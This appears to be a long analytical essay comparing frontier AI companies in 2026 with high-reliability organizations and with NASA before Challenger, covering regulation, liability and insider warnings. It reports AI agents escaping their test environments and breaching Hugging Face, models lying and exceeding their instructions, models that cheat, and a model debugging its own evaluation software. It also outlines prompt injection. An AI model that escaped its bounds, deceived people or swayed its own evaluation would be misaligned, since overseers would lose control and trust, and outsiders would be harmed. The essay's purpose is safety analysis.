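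Agents may be able to take on some of the operational work. OpenAI estimates that from August to mid-October they succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. At those rates, agents are useful as additional monitors of a training run but not as the only ones, and people have good reason to check agents' changes to live services carefully.

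Dividing the company this way could also shorten Arnold's eight years. The people who run the clusters, approve the riskiest tests and maintain the shutdown controls are a small part of an AI company, and it could hire some of them from power plants or air traffic control. Researchers would still have to accept being refused by those people, and the attitudes GAO found at Los Alamos suggest that gaining their acceptance would take longer.

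## What outside pressures keep organizations reliable, and does the AI industry have them?

Researchers have more reason to accept a safety engineer's refusal if ignoring it would get their company into trouble with outsiders. Todd La Porte, one of the founders of the Berkeley group, thought the organizations it studied needed outsiders to keep demanding reliability and paying for it, because good habits alone could not have kept them reliable.

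### La Porte's conditions

*High Reliability Organizations: Unlikely, Demanding and at Risk* (La Porte, 1996) argues that organizations need outside pressure to stay reliable. Reliability costs money every year, and when it works no accidents happen, so leaders are always tempted to spend a little less on it. In La Porte's account, well-informed outsiders have to keep watching, and they need channels that bring them timely, credible information. Somebody also has to pay for spare capacity, such as extra crew and time for training. Members of Congress, who fly home most weekends, watch air traffic control in this way, as do the airlines and the pilots' unions.

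The organizations that La Porte and Consolini discussed also faced little competition. Air traffic control and the Navy are publicly funded, and PG&E was a regulated monopoly, so it could recover approved costs from customers who had no other supplier.

Shelter from competition isn't enough to keep an organization reliable. After PG&E's gas pipeline exploded at San Bruno in 2010, an audit for California's utility regulator found that the company had collected more than $100 million for gas safety and operations over the years and spent it on other things, including profits and bonuses. PG&E had the money, but nobody outside the company was checking closely enough how it was spent.

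### Competition and money

AI developers compete with one another for customers, staff and investors. Thomas describes how a company that invests more in safety can lose customers because it releases its models later, and may then lose the investors who would have paid for the computing power for its next model. According to Thomas, OpenAI responded to this pressure by cutting the time it spent testing models before release.

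Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where all of them would be better off if they all slowed down, but each does better by going fast whatever the others do. How strong the dilemma is depends on how much a company loses by slowing down alone. OpenAI seems to have lost little ground by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, though one case can't settle the question.

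Spare capacity is harder for an AI developer to protect than it was for a utility. For example, monitoring AI agents takes computing power that researchers want for experiments. A utility could raise its rates to cover such a cost once its regulator agreed. An AI developer has to absorb the cost or raise its prices while its rivals don't.

By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed to sell shares to the public, and both were also saying that the world might need a way to slow AI down, Semafor reported. OpenAI then postponed its sale. *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race* (Ingham, 2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that it would be "ill-advised" to go public in 2026 given everything happening with safety. But the date had started to slip in July, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* suggested a financial reason: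 Anthropic was growing faster, and OpenAI was still burning cash. Both reasons may be true. Staying private shields OpenAI from some shareholder pressure, but it also lets the company avoid the regular disclosures that securities law requires of public companies, which would have given outsiders more information about it.

### Anthropic's revised policy

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to hold back models if its safeguards were not adequate for their dangerous abilities. The February 2026 revision separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and some of the most demanding safeguards are now among the industry recommendations. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

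Anthropic's main stated reason for changing its promise was competition, since it saw little sense in binding only itself if rivals were going ahead anyway. It also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. The argument about competition is serious, because a careful company that stops may leave the field to careless ones. But the old promise was meant for exactly the situation in which keeping it would hurt the company, and Anthropic changed it without needing anyone's permission. California's SB 53, which had taken effect the month before, requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't let the state refuse the change.

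Anthropic's behavior later in the year makes it hard to accept fully Thomas's conclusion that the structure of the market left the company no choice. In mid-August it still insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that it had paused some training by September 2. The market had hardly changed in those weeks, but Anthropic had seen its main rival pause and had been dealing with break-ins by its own agents.

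### The September calls for a slowdown

Around the time OpenAI filed for its share sale, Altman called for an international body that could slow frontier development when needed, according to Semafor. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees and executives of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

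On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and argued that the slowdown should begin. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was the Hugging Face breach. Amodei thought that a swarm of agents as badly misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the breach had happened to it, which applies the high-reliability principle of preoccupation with failure to another organization's failure.

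Amodei had thought a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about misaligned agents. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
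2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the essay, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He added that progress would still be rapid, though slower than it could be, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026).

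The agreement had limits from the start. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). President Trump rejected the idea two days after the essay came out, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). The Treasury had already objected that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei partly agrees, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

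Others distrusted the companies calling for a slowdown. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know they were trying to capture their regulators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, had just had two profitable quarters, and had a share sale coming up. A company in the lead has the least to lose from a rule that slows everybody. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few American companies writing the rules among themselves under an antitrust waiver.

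The first step has made the most progress. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November 30, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. It would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the most advanced development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the essay disclosed that Anthropic had delayed some training. The second step has produced plans for a standards body, and the third a US–China hotline for incidents.

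So far, the calls for a slowdown have changed who gets inside the companies more than how fast the companies move. Product releases show no clear slowdown. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month. Both might have come sooner without the calls, but nobody outside the companies can check.

### What regulators can do and see

The most general duties come from state laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require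 annual independent audits, which start in 2028. Anthropic supported all three laws.

The state holds each developer to a framework the developer wrote itself, and a vague framework is easier to follow than a precise one. The fines are also small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, an amount OpenAI lost from operations about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

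A fine deters a company from skipping a safeguard only if

*q* × *F* > *S*

where *q* is the chance of getting caught, *F* is the fine and *S* is the saving. If skipping a safeguard saves $50 million and counts as one violation, a $1 million fine can't deter anyone, even if the state catches every case. The laws probably work more through embarrassment and through the evidence they give to plaintiffs, both of which could cost far more than the fine.

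*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the approach of California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Regulators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed. Under SB 53, companies therefore design their own precautions and disclose the results, and public bodies check what they say. The report acknowledges that the means of checking still need to be built. California has yet to decide how detailed companies' frameworks must be or how officials should sort incident reports, and it needs more people who can evaluate models.

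Those people are scarce. Thomas notes that much of what a regulator would need to know is secret or exists only in the heads of company staff, and that government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit anyone who could interpret it. The Carnegie report's author notes give a small illustration. One writer has since joined California's emergency services office, which receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers is now at OpenAI.

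Inspectors' access also varies widely depending on who grants it. The NRC stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants, and they can go almost anywhere without notice. California officials receive documents from AI developers but have no routine right to read the logs behind them. An embedded evaluator at Anthropic can have an office, a badge and a company laptop, and may see more than any state official, including how the company trains its models. But the company invited the evaluator and can withdraw the invitation. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that until companies settle and publish what they are committing to, this kind of oversight remains voluntary and under company control.

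Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, because government supervisors work inside the largest banks. Those supervisors have legal powers, and the bank can't remove them. Even so, supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank had the access and the information but acted too slowly. When the bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not pressed hard enough to get the problems fixed.

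### Liability and insurance

Courts could supply some of the missing pressure, but a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose an accident caused $500 billion in damage and the developer could pay only $50 billion before going bankrupt. Its owners would have reason to care about only a tenth of the harm, even if every victim sued and won. Like the research director in the earlier example, they would pause too rarely. Thomas expects developers to discount the risk of catastrophic lawsuits for this reason. Liability should work better for smaller accidents, where the company can pay the full damages.

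One proposed remedy is to make companies pay punitive damages after near misses, while they still have money. Thomas objects that legislators or judges would have to define a near miss, and that their definition would soon be out of date.

Insurers have little power over frontier developers while insurance is optional, but they could still do some good. According to Thomas, cybersecurity insurers eventually reduced their clients' risks, mostly because clients adopted basic, long-established precautions, such as installing software updates promptly and using a second proof of identity at login. AI insurers could probably do the same for the basics of agent security, such as checking for open routes to the internet, but they would know much less about what to require for a new kind of training.

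### Customers and the public

Amodei thinks the market can also reward caution. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers and the press. This is his account of his own company, but the effect is plausible for recruits, who are few, expensive to hire and well informed.

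Customers know much less. They notice when a model lies to them or exceeds its instructions, the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, and they can switch to another developer. But they cannot tell that a developer left its monitors off during a test. Hugging Face bore the damage from the July breach, and most people who pay for ChatGPT lost nothing.

Public opinion is strong but not very specific. Thomas cites a survey in which 80% of US adults wanted the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slowed. Berkowitz describes politicians returning to the subject 51 days before the midterm elections, with Senator Bernie Sanders pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes an interviewee who thinks voters used the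 midterms to show that they were "unhappy about AI". A law would still have to get past a president who has dismissed calls for regulation, and Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

Much of the public's unhappiness with AI concerns jobs and data centers, but the outside watchers La Porte described knew enough to ask about a particular procedure. An angry public can get a law passed, but people with more expertise have to judge whether it is working.

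### The airline counterexample

The airline industry suggests that companies can compete hard and still be reliable. US airlines have competed fiercely on price since Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, and several of the biggest have gone bankrupt. Yet between February 2009 and January 2025, no large US passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, asked Huamani and Chan what would happen if people judged AI as they judge airlines, by whether it runs on time and hasn't crashed. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, argues more generally that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

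Airlines can compete this hard because the law removes most of the ways they could compete by being less safe.

| Part of the system | In US aviation | In frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | The FAA must approve every aircraft design, airline and pilot, and can ground a whole fleet | Nobody needs a license to train or release a model |
| Accident investigation | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, takes charge of the evidence and publishes its findings | The company decides whom to invite and what they may examine |
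| Visible accidents | A crash kills customers and crew, and the public knows within hours | Agents can break into a system months before their developer notices |
| Insurance | An airline can't carry passengers without it | Optional |

Air traffic control is one of the original high-reliability organizations, and it serves a competitive industry. Airlines compete, but they all fly under controllers who work for a single public agency with no competitors, and no airline can save money by choosing less distance between its aircraft and others. AI developers have no such shared service. Each builds its own test environments and decides how much isolation to pay for.

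Aviation also shows what happens when part of the system weakens. Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to keep up with Airbus, and the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide only after two crashes had killed 346 people. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States, and the affair cost Boeing more than $20 billion, a far stronger deterrent than any AI developer faces.

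Good information doesn't guarantee action either. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that existing data showed helicopters and airliners had come too close to each other near that airport more than 15,000 times in just over three years. The FAA had the warnings but did not move the helicopter route. The NTSB, as an independent investigator, could at least say so publicly within weeks of the collision.

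Amodei wants to begin with certification. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes regulating frontier models roughly as the FAA regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed, or reverse its release. Every American developer would have to meet the same minimum standard, which matters more than protection from competition. But the power to block, as he describes it, applies to deployment, which would be too late for a breach like the one in July. Independent investigation might be easier to start with, because it doesn't require advance agreement on what a safe model is.

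In the 1920s, aircraft makers and operators lobbied Congress for federal safety rules because crashes were frightening off passengers, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. OpenAI is now asking for mandatory national requirements too, but it has less at stake than the aviation companies did, because customers already buy its products without them.

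## Do AI companies resemble NASA before Challenger or a high-reliability organization?

In 1986 NASA had public funding and close attention from Congress, two of the outside supports that La Porte thought reliable organizations needed. On January 28 it launched the space shuttle *Challenger* despite engineers' warnings, and all seven people aboard died. Critics of AI companies often compare them to NASA at that time. How well the comparison fits depends on what NASA did wrong, which people still disagree about.

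### The damaged O-rings

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of thin rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. Engineers designed the joints on the assumption that gas would never damage the rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, technicians took apart a booster and found that gas had burned away part of a ring.

NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, studied the eroded O-rings and kept flying. Engineers cut into test rings and found that the rings still sealed until the cuts were about three times as deep as the erosion they had seen, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that nobody fully understood the joint.

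In December 1982 NASA recognized that the second ring might not back up the first, and moved the joint to its list of parts whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. Its rules required a backup for such parts, so the program granted the joint a waiver. In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far, soot blew past a first ring. That April, gas burned through a first ring and damaged the second ring behind it. NASA then made the problem a formal constraint on launching, but its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived the constraint before every later flight.

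### The eve of launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the morning, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida held a teleconference about the Challenger launch. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA's Lawrence Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted NASA to wait until April.

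Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about half an hour. A senior executive told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed, without polling the engineers, to recommend a launch, and Thiokol faxed NASA the signed recommendation. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign it. Nobody told the officials who made the final decision about the disagreement. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after liftoff.

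The engineers were right, but they had not made their case well. They concentrated on flights with damaged rings, and one of those had flown at 75°F, so cold didn't seem to explain much. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at the flights without damage. All four launches below 65°F had damaged rings in the joints between segments, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones whose boosters NASA had recovered. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be

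(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 0.004, or about 1 in 250

This slightly overstates the evidence, because the 65-degree cutoff was chosen after the accident, but most of the data existed that night. An AI developer that studies only the transcripts its monitors flag could make the same mistake.

### Gamble or drift?

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the managers had followed NASA's rules. She had started from roughly the simpler explanation, that they knew they were gambling with seven lives and put the schedule first. NASA had planned 15 flights for 1986, and Thiokol was negotiating a new contract, but Vaughan gave up this explanation after going through more than 100,000 pages of NASA documents. The waivers had looked like rule-breaking at first, but NASA had rules for granting them.

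The standard had moved through what Vaughan called normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because earlier departures did no visible harm. Engineers who objected on January 27 had helped analyze the earlier damage and had accepted that analysis as a reason to keep flying. Vaughan also described two conditions that made the drift easier. Tight schedules and budgets had become so ordinary that people no longer experienced them as pressure to cut corners. The second condition, which Vaughan called structural secrecy, was that information was scattered across offices and each level of review received a shorter summary than the one below.

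Kroll and colleagues also use Vaughan's term, but put more weight on pressure. In their account, a few engineers warned repeatedly about the cold, but pressures at NASA and Thiokol kept their warnings from determining the decision. The two explanations overlap, since Vaughan never denied that NASA was under pressure, but they suggest different remedies. If the managers gambled, NASA could have replaced them with more scrupulous people, but those people would probably have launched too if the standard had drifted.

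### Why it happened again

The Columbia board consulted Vaughan and gave a chapter of its 2003 report to the resemblance between the two accidents. Falling foam had come to seem acceptable in the same way as O-ring damage. During *Columbia*'s last flight, engineers asked three times for pictures of the damaged wing, and managers did not pursue the requests. Engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, as they had on the eve of *Challenger*'s launch, and this time they needed the pictures to prove it. NASA had reorganized its safety work after 1986, but the board concluded that the agency had never fixed the underlying causes.

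One terrible accident may not be enough to fix AI companies. The *Challenger* accident grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years, but NASA's old habits still came back. According to *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 forum post, industry leaders speak of needing an "AI Chernobyl" to bring about proper regulation.

The post recommends an earlier NASA as the model. After a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in 1967, the agency halted crewed Apollo flights for about twenty months, redesigned the spacecraft and then reached the Moon. The post is too generous in saying that NASA skipped no step on the way. In December 1968 it sent Apollo 8 around the Moon before any crew had flown the lunar lander, partly because the lander was late and officials feared that the Soviet Union would get there first.

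Arjen Boin and Paul Schulman argued in *Public Administration Review* in 2008 that NASA never was a high-reliability organization (HRO) and could not have been one, and they criticized the Columbia board for judging it by that standard. An HRO knows its technology thoroughly, decides in advance which events must never happen, and stops when conditions leave the range it understands. NASA built new vehicles to do things nobody had done before, and it would hardly have flown if it had waited to understand them that well. Boin and Schulman thought it fairer to judge NASA as an organization that seeks reliability without being able to guarantee it.

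An AI developer understands its models less well than NASA understood the shuttle, so it can fairly ask for the same allowance for experimental technology. But that allowance wouldn't excuse the *Challenger* launch, because NASA had declared the shuttle operational in 1982, after only four test flights, and then treated surprising damage as routine. An organization that admits it is experimenting has more reason to take surprises seriously.

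### What insiders have reported

Three former OpenAI employees have made the best-known complaints about the company's culture, and each had seen a different part of it.

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote in May 2024 that safety had come second to products. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by 2023, but Leike said the team had struggled to get what it needed. William Saunders, who had worked on the same team, said that summer that he had come to fear OpenAI was more like the *Titanic* than the Apollo program. In September 2024 he told a Senate subcommittee that, for long periods, security weaknesses would have let hundreds of employees steal the company's most advanced models. This testimony is more useful evidence than the *Titanic* comparison because OpenAI could check it and fix the weaknesses. Both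 men's accounts are now more than two years old.

David Robinson's essay in *The Atlantic* is much more recent. According to Japan Today, Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models and led the drafting of the *Preparedness Framework*, so the essay partly criticizes a system that Robinson helped to build. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's quotations, reports the most specific charge, that in three and a half years at OpenAI Robinson never met a colleague with experience of making airplanes fly safely, running reactors without meltdowns, or keeping a growing financial system from collapsing. Robinson also says colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom got to consider big changes. In Vaughan's account, people at NASA were similarly too absorbed in meeting the schedule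 to notice its effect on their judgment.

In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) quotes Robinson's view that AI companies don't know how to take enough care, "but other people do". Robinson also cites OpenAI board member Paul Christiano. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined the board a few weeks earlier, wrote that there was a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Robinson reasons that if this is right, the company must stop relying on trial and error, because it may not get a second try.

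OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and listed improvements to its security and monitoring. Its statement, as Bot Mutiny relays it, doesn't address the charge about experience, although the company could answer it with a count of staff. Some commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that departing employees raise ethical concerns only once they have made their money, while others replied that people without money can rarely afford to speak out. Robinson acknowledges having hired a public relations firm, but motives matter less for claims that OpenAI could easily refute.

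All three worked on safety and later left, so this evidence has the opposite selection problem from the HRO studies, which chose organizations that seemed to be doing well. People who stayed because they thought the company was careful enough have had less reason to write essays. But the complaints span several years and all describe pressure to release products, and the emails to executives before the Hugging Face breach support them.

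### What outsiders see

In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to products vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI agent reading it will obey them. Models can't reliably resist these attacks, yet companies keep giving agents more power to act on text from strangers. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes Rehberger's explanation that people lower their guard "because 'it worked last time.'"

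This closely matches the O-ring case, because companies know about the weakness and mistake the lack of a disaster for a margin of safety. But it is evidence more about how companies sell and use agents than about how they run their research. In the best-known incidents of 2026, agents got out of their test environments without an attacker tricking them.

The Apollo post makes a similar argument about Anthropic, reporting that the company, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating that same model. Anthropic's report on the model acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence the measurement of its abilities, and said Anthropic was monitoring this risk. NASA also documented a departure from good practice and carried on in the case of the O-rings, but a single episode at Anthropic doesn't establish a drift. The post also asserts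 that nobody independently checked the affected software, without showing how its author could know.

Kroll and colleagues list safety reviews without a veto among the signs of bad incentives, and "AI race" talk among the signs of a permanent rush. Their specific evidence comes mostly from older cases, such as that of a Meta executive who named a conference room "Only Good News". Their most useful observation is that the *Challenger* engineers were allowed to dissent, and were heard by more than thirty people, but had no power over the decision. The OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring seem to have been in the same position.

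### Grades and headcounts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the broadest attempt to compare the companies. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, four of which are shown here beside the overall grade.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
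| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F |

The reviewers relied on public documents and a survey. Each reviewer decided how much each indicator counted. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes companies that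 publish their models' weights.

The grades are also weak evidence of how a company behaves when something goes wrong. NASA, too, had thorough paperwork in 1985, the year before the Challenger accident. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3 and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, slightly ahead of Anthropic, because of its broad testing and its work with outside testers. By that date, OpenAI's agents had been getting onto the internet for about a week and one of its teams had noticed, but the reviewers couldn't have known.

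The index is more informative about written commitments. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. NASA's shuttle engineers accepted more damage because they had persuaded themselves that it was safe, whereas Anthropic openly cited competition as a reason for its change. Outsiders can challenge a public revision more easily than silent drift, but such a revision is also closer to the deliberate trade-off that Vaughan did not find at NASA.

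Staffing is another rough measure. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) suggested in March that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Reports put about 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Mentat notes that Olson's counting method is undisclosed. The total could change a lot depending on whether it includes content moderators or policy staff.

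Hiring also gives some indication of priorities. Epoch AI found that over about a year, sales and related jobs grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. However, job postings don't show how many positions were filled, and OpenAI's own tally shows its safety work growing quickly in 2026. A large safety staff also doesn't help if nobody consults it. NASA had safety specialists in January 1986, but nobody thought to invite one to the teleconference before the Challenger launch.

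### Evidence against the comparison

AI companies have done several things that NASA didn't do before *Challenger*. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of incidents that harmed nobody, including some that outsiders would probably never have discovered. Both have also let outside investigators read transcripts and interview staff, while outsiders examined NASA's O-ring decisions only after seven people had died.

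AI companies have also withheld models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's decision in August to slow work on Astra is even stronger evidence against the comparison with NASA, because the company acted on doubt alone. Managers treated the same kind of uncertainty as a reason to go ahead on the eve of *Challenger*'s launch.

Much of this came after the Hugging Face breach, and organizations usually behave well just after a scare, as NASA did. OpenAI also disclosed the wiki incident only after outsiders had found it. Finding out whether the new habits last will take another year or two, and probably a pause that costs a company a lot of money.

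### Feature by feature

| | NASA before *Challenger* | High-reliability organization | Frontier AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small faults | Engineers analyzed the damage and NASA flew again | One lost tool grounds every aircraft | Mixed. OpenAI let a run continue on June 27, but now publishes minor incidents. |
| Burden of proof | Engineers had to show that a launch was unsafe | A suspicion is enough to stop work | Changing at OpenAI, unclear elsewhere |
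| Power of experts | Managers reversed the engineers' advice | Experts decide in an emergency, whatever their rank | Often only advisory, with executives deciding |
| Schedule | 15 flights planned for the year | Spare crew and time for training | Intense competition, though some companies have withheld models |
| Knowledge of the technology | Partial | Thorough | Poor, with new models every few months |
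| Movement of warnings | Stopped below the officials who approved the launch | Constant talk between ranks and teams | Failed at OpenAI before July, mostly unknown elsewhere |
| Outside scrutiny | Congress and the press, who knew little about O-rings | Well-informed regulators and customers | State reporting laws, and evaluators whom the companies invite |

No frontier developer comes close to matching the whole HRO column. The closest resemblance to NASA is OpenAI between late May and early July 2026, when staff saw agents out of bounds more than once and the work went on. Even there, Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy may fit better than her more famous one, the normalization of deviance. At NASA, largely the same group of people examined O-ring damage for four years and grew used to it, whereas the signs at OpenAI were scattered among different teams over about six weeks. If structural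 secrecy is the better fit, shared logs and better handovers would help OpenAI more than a campaign against complacency. Staff may also have grown used to models that cheat, but showing that would require a record of earlier alerts and the reasons people gave for closing them.

Anthropic has the best grades and has given METR broader access than OpenAI gave its investigators. It did not notice a January break-in until August, but this was a failure of detection, since the company could not have come to treat the break-in as normal before it knew about it. The weakened pledge and the self-debugging model are more worrying signs.

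The Future of Life Institute's reviewers couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' agreement, and there is too little public evidence to say how its staff treat small anomalies. The reviewers thought Meta had undermined a reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing an agreement not to criticize the company. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had published no full safety framework, so their low grades largely reflect what they haven't disclosed, and outsiders can't tell how careful their engineers are.

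Vaughan could reconstruct NASA's reasoning because a presidential commission had questioned the participants under oath and the government had kept the records. Even the commission depended on McDonald's candor. About two weeks after the accident, he spoke up at a closed hearing to say that Thiokol had first recommended against launching. Thiokol demoted him. After members of Congress threatened the company's contracts, it reinstated him and put him in charge of redesigning the joint.
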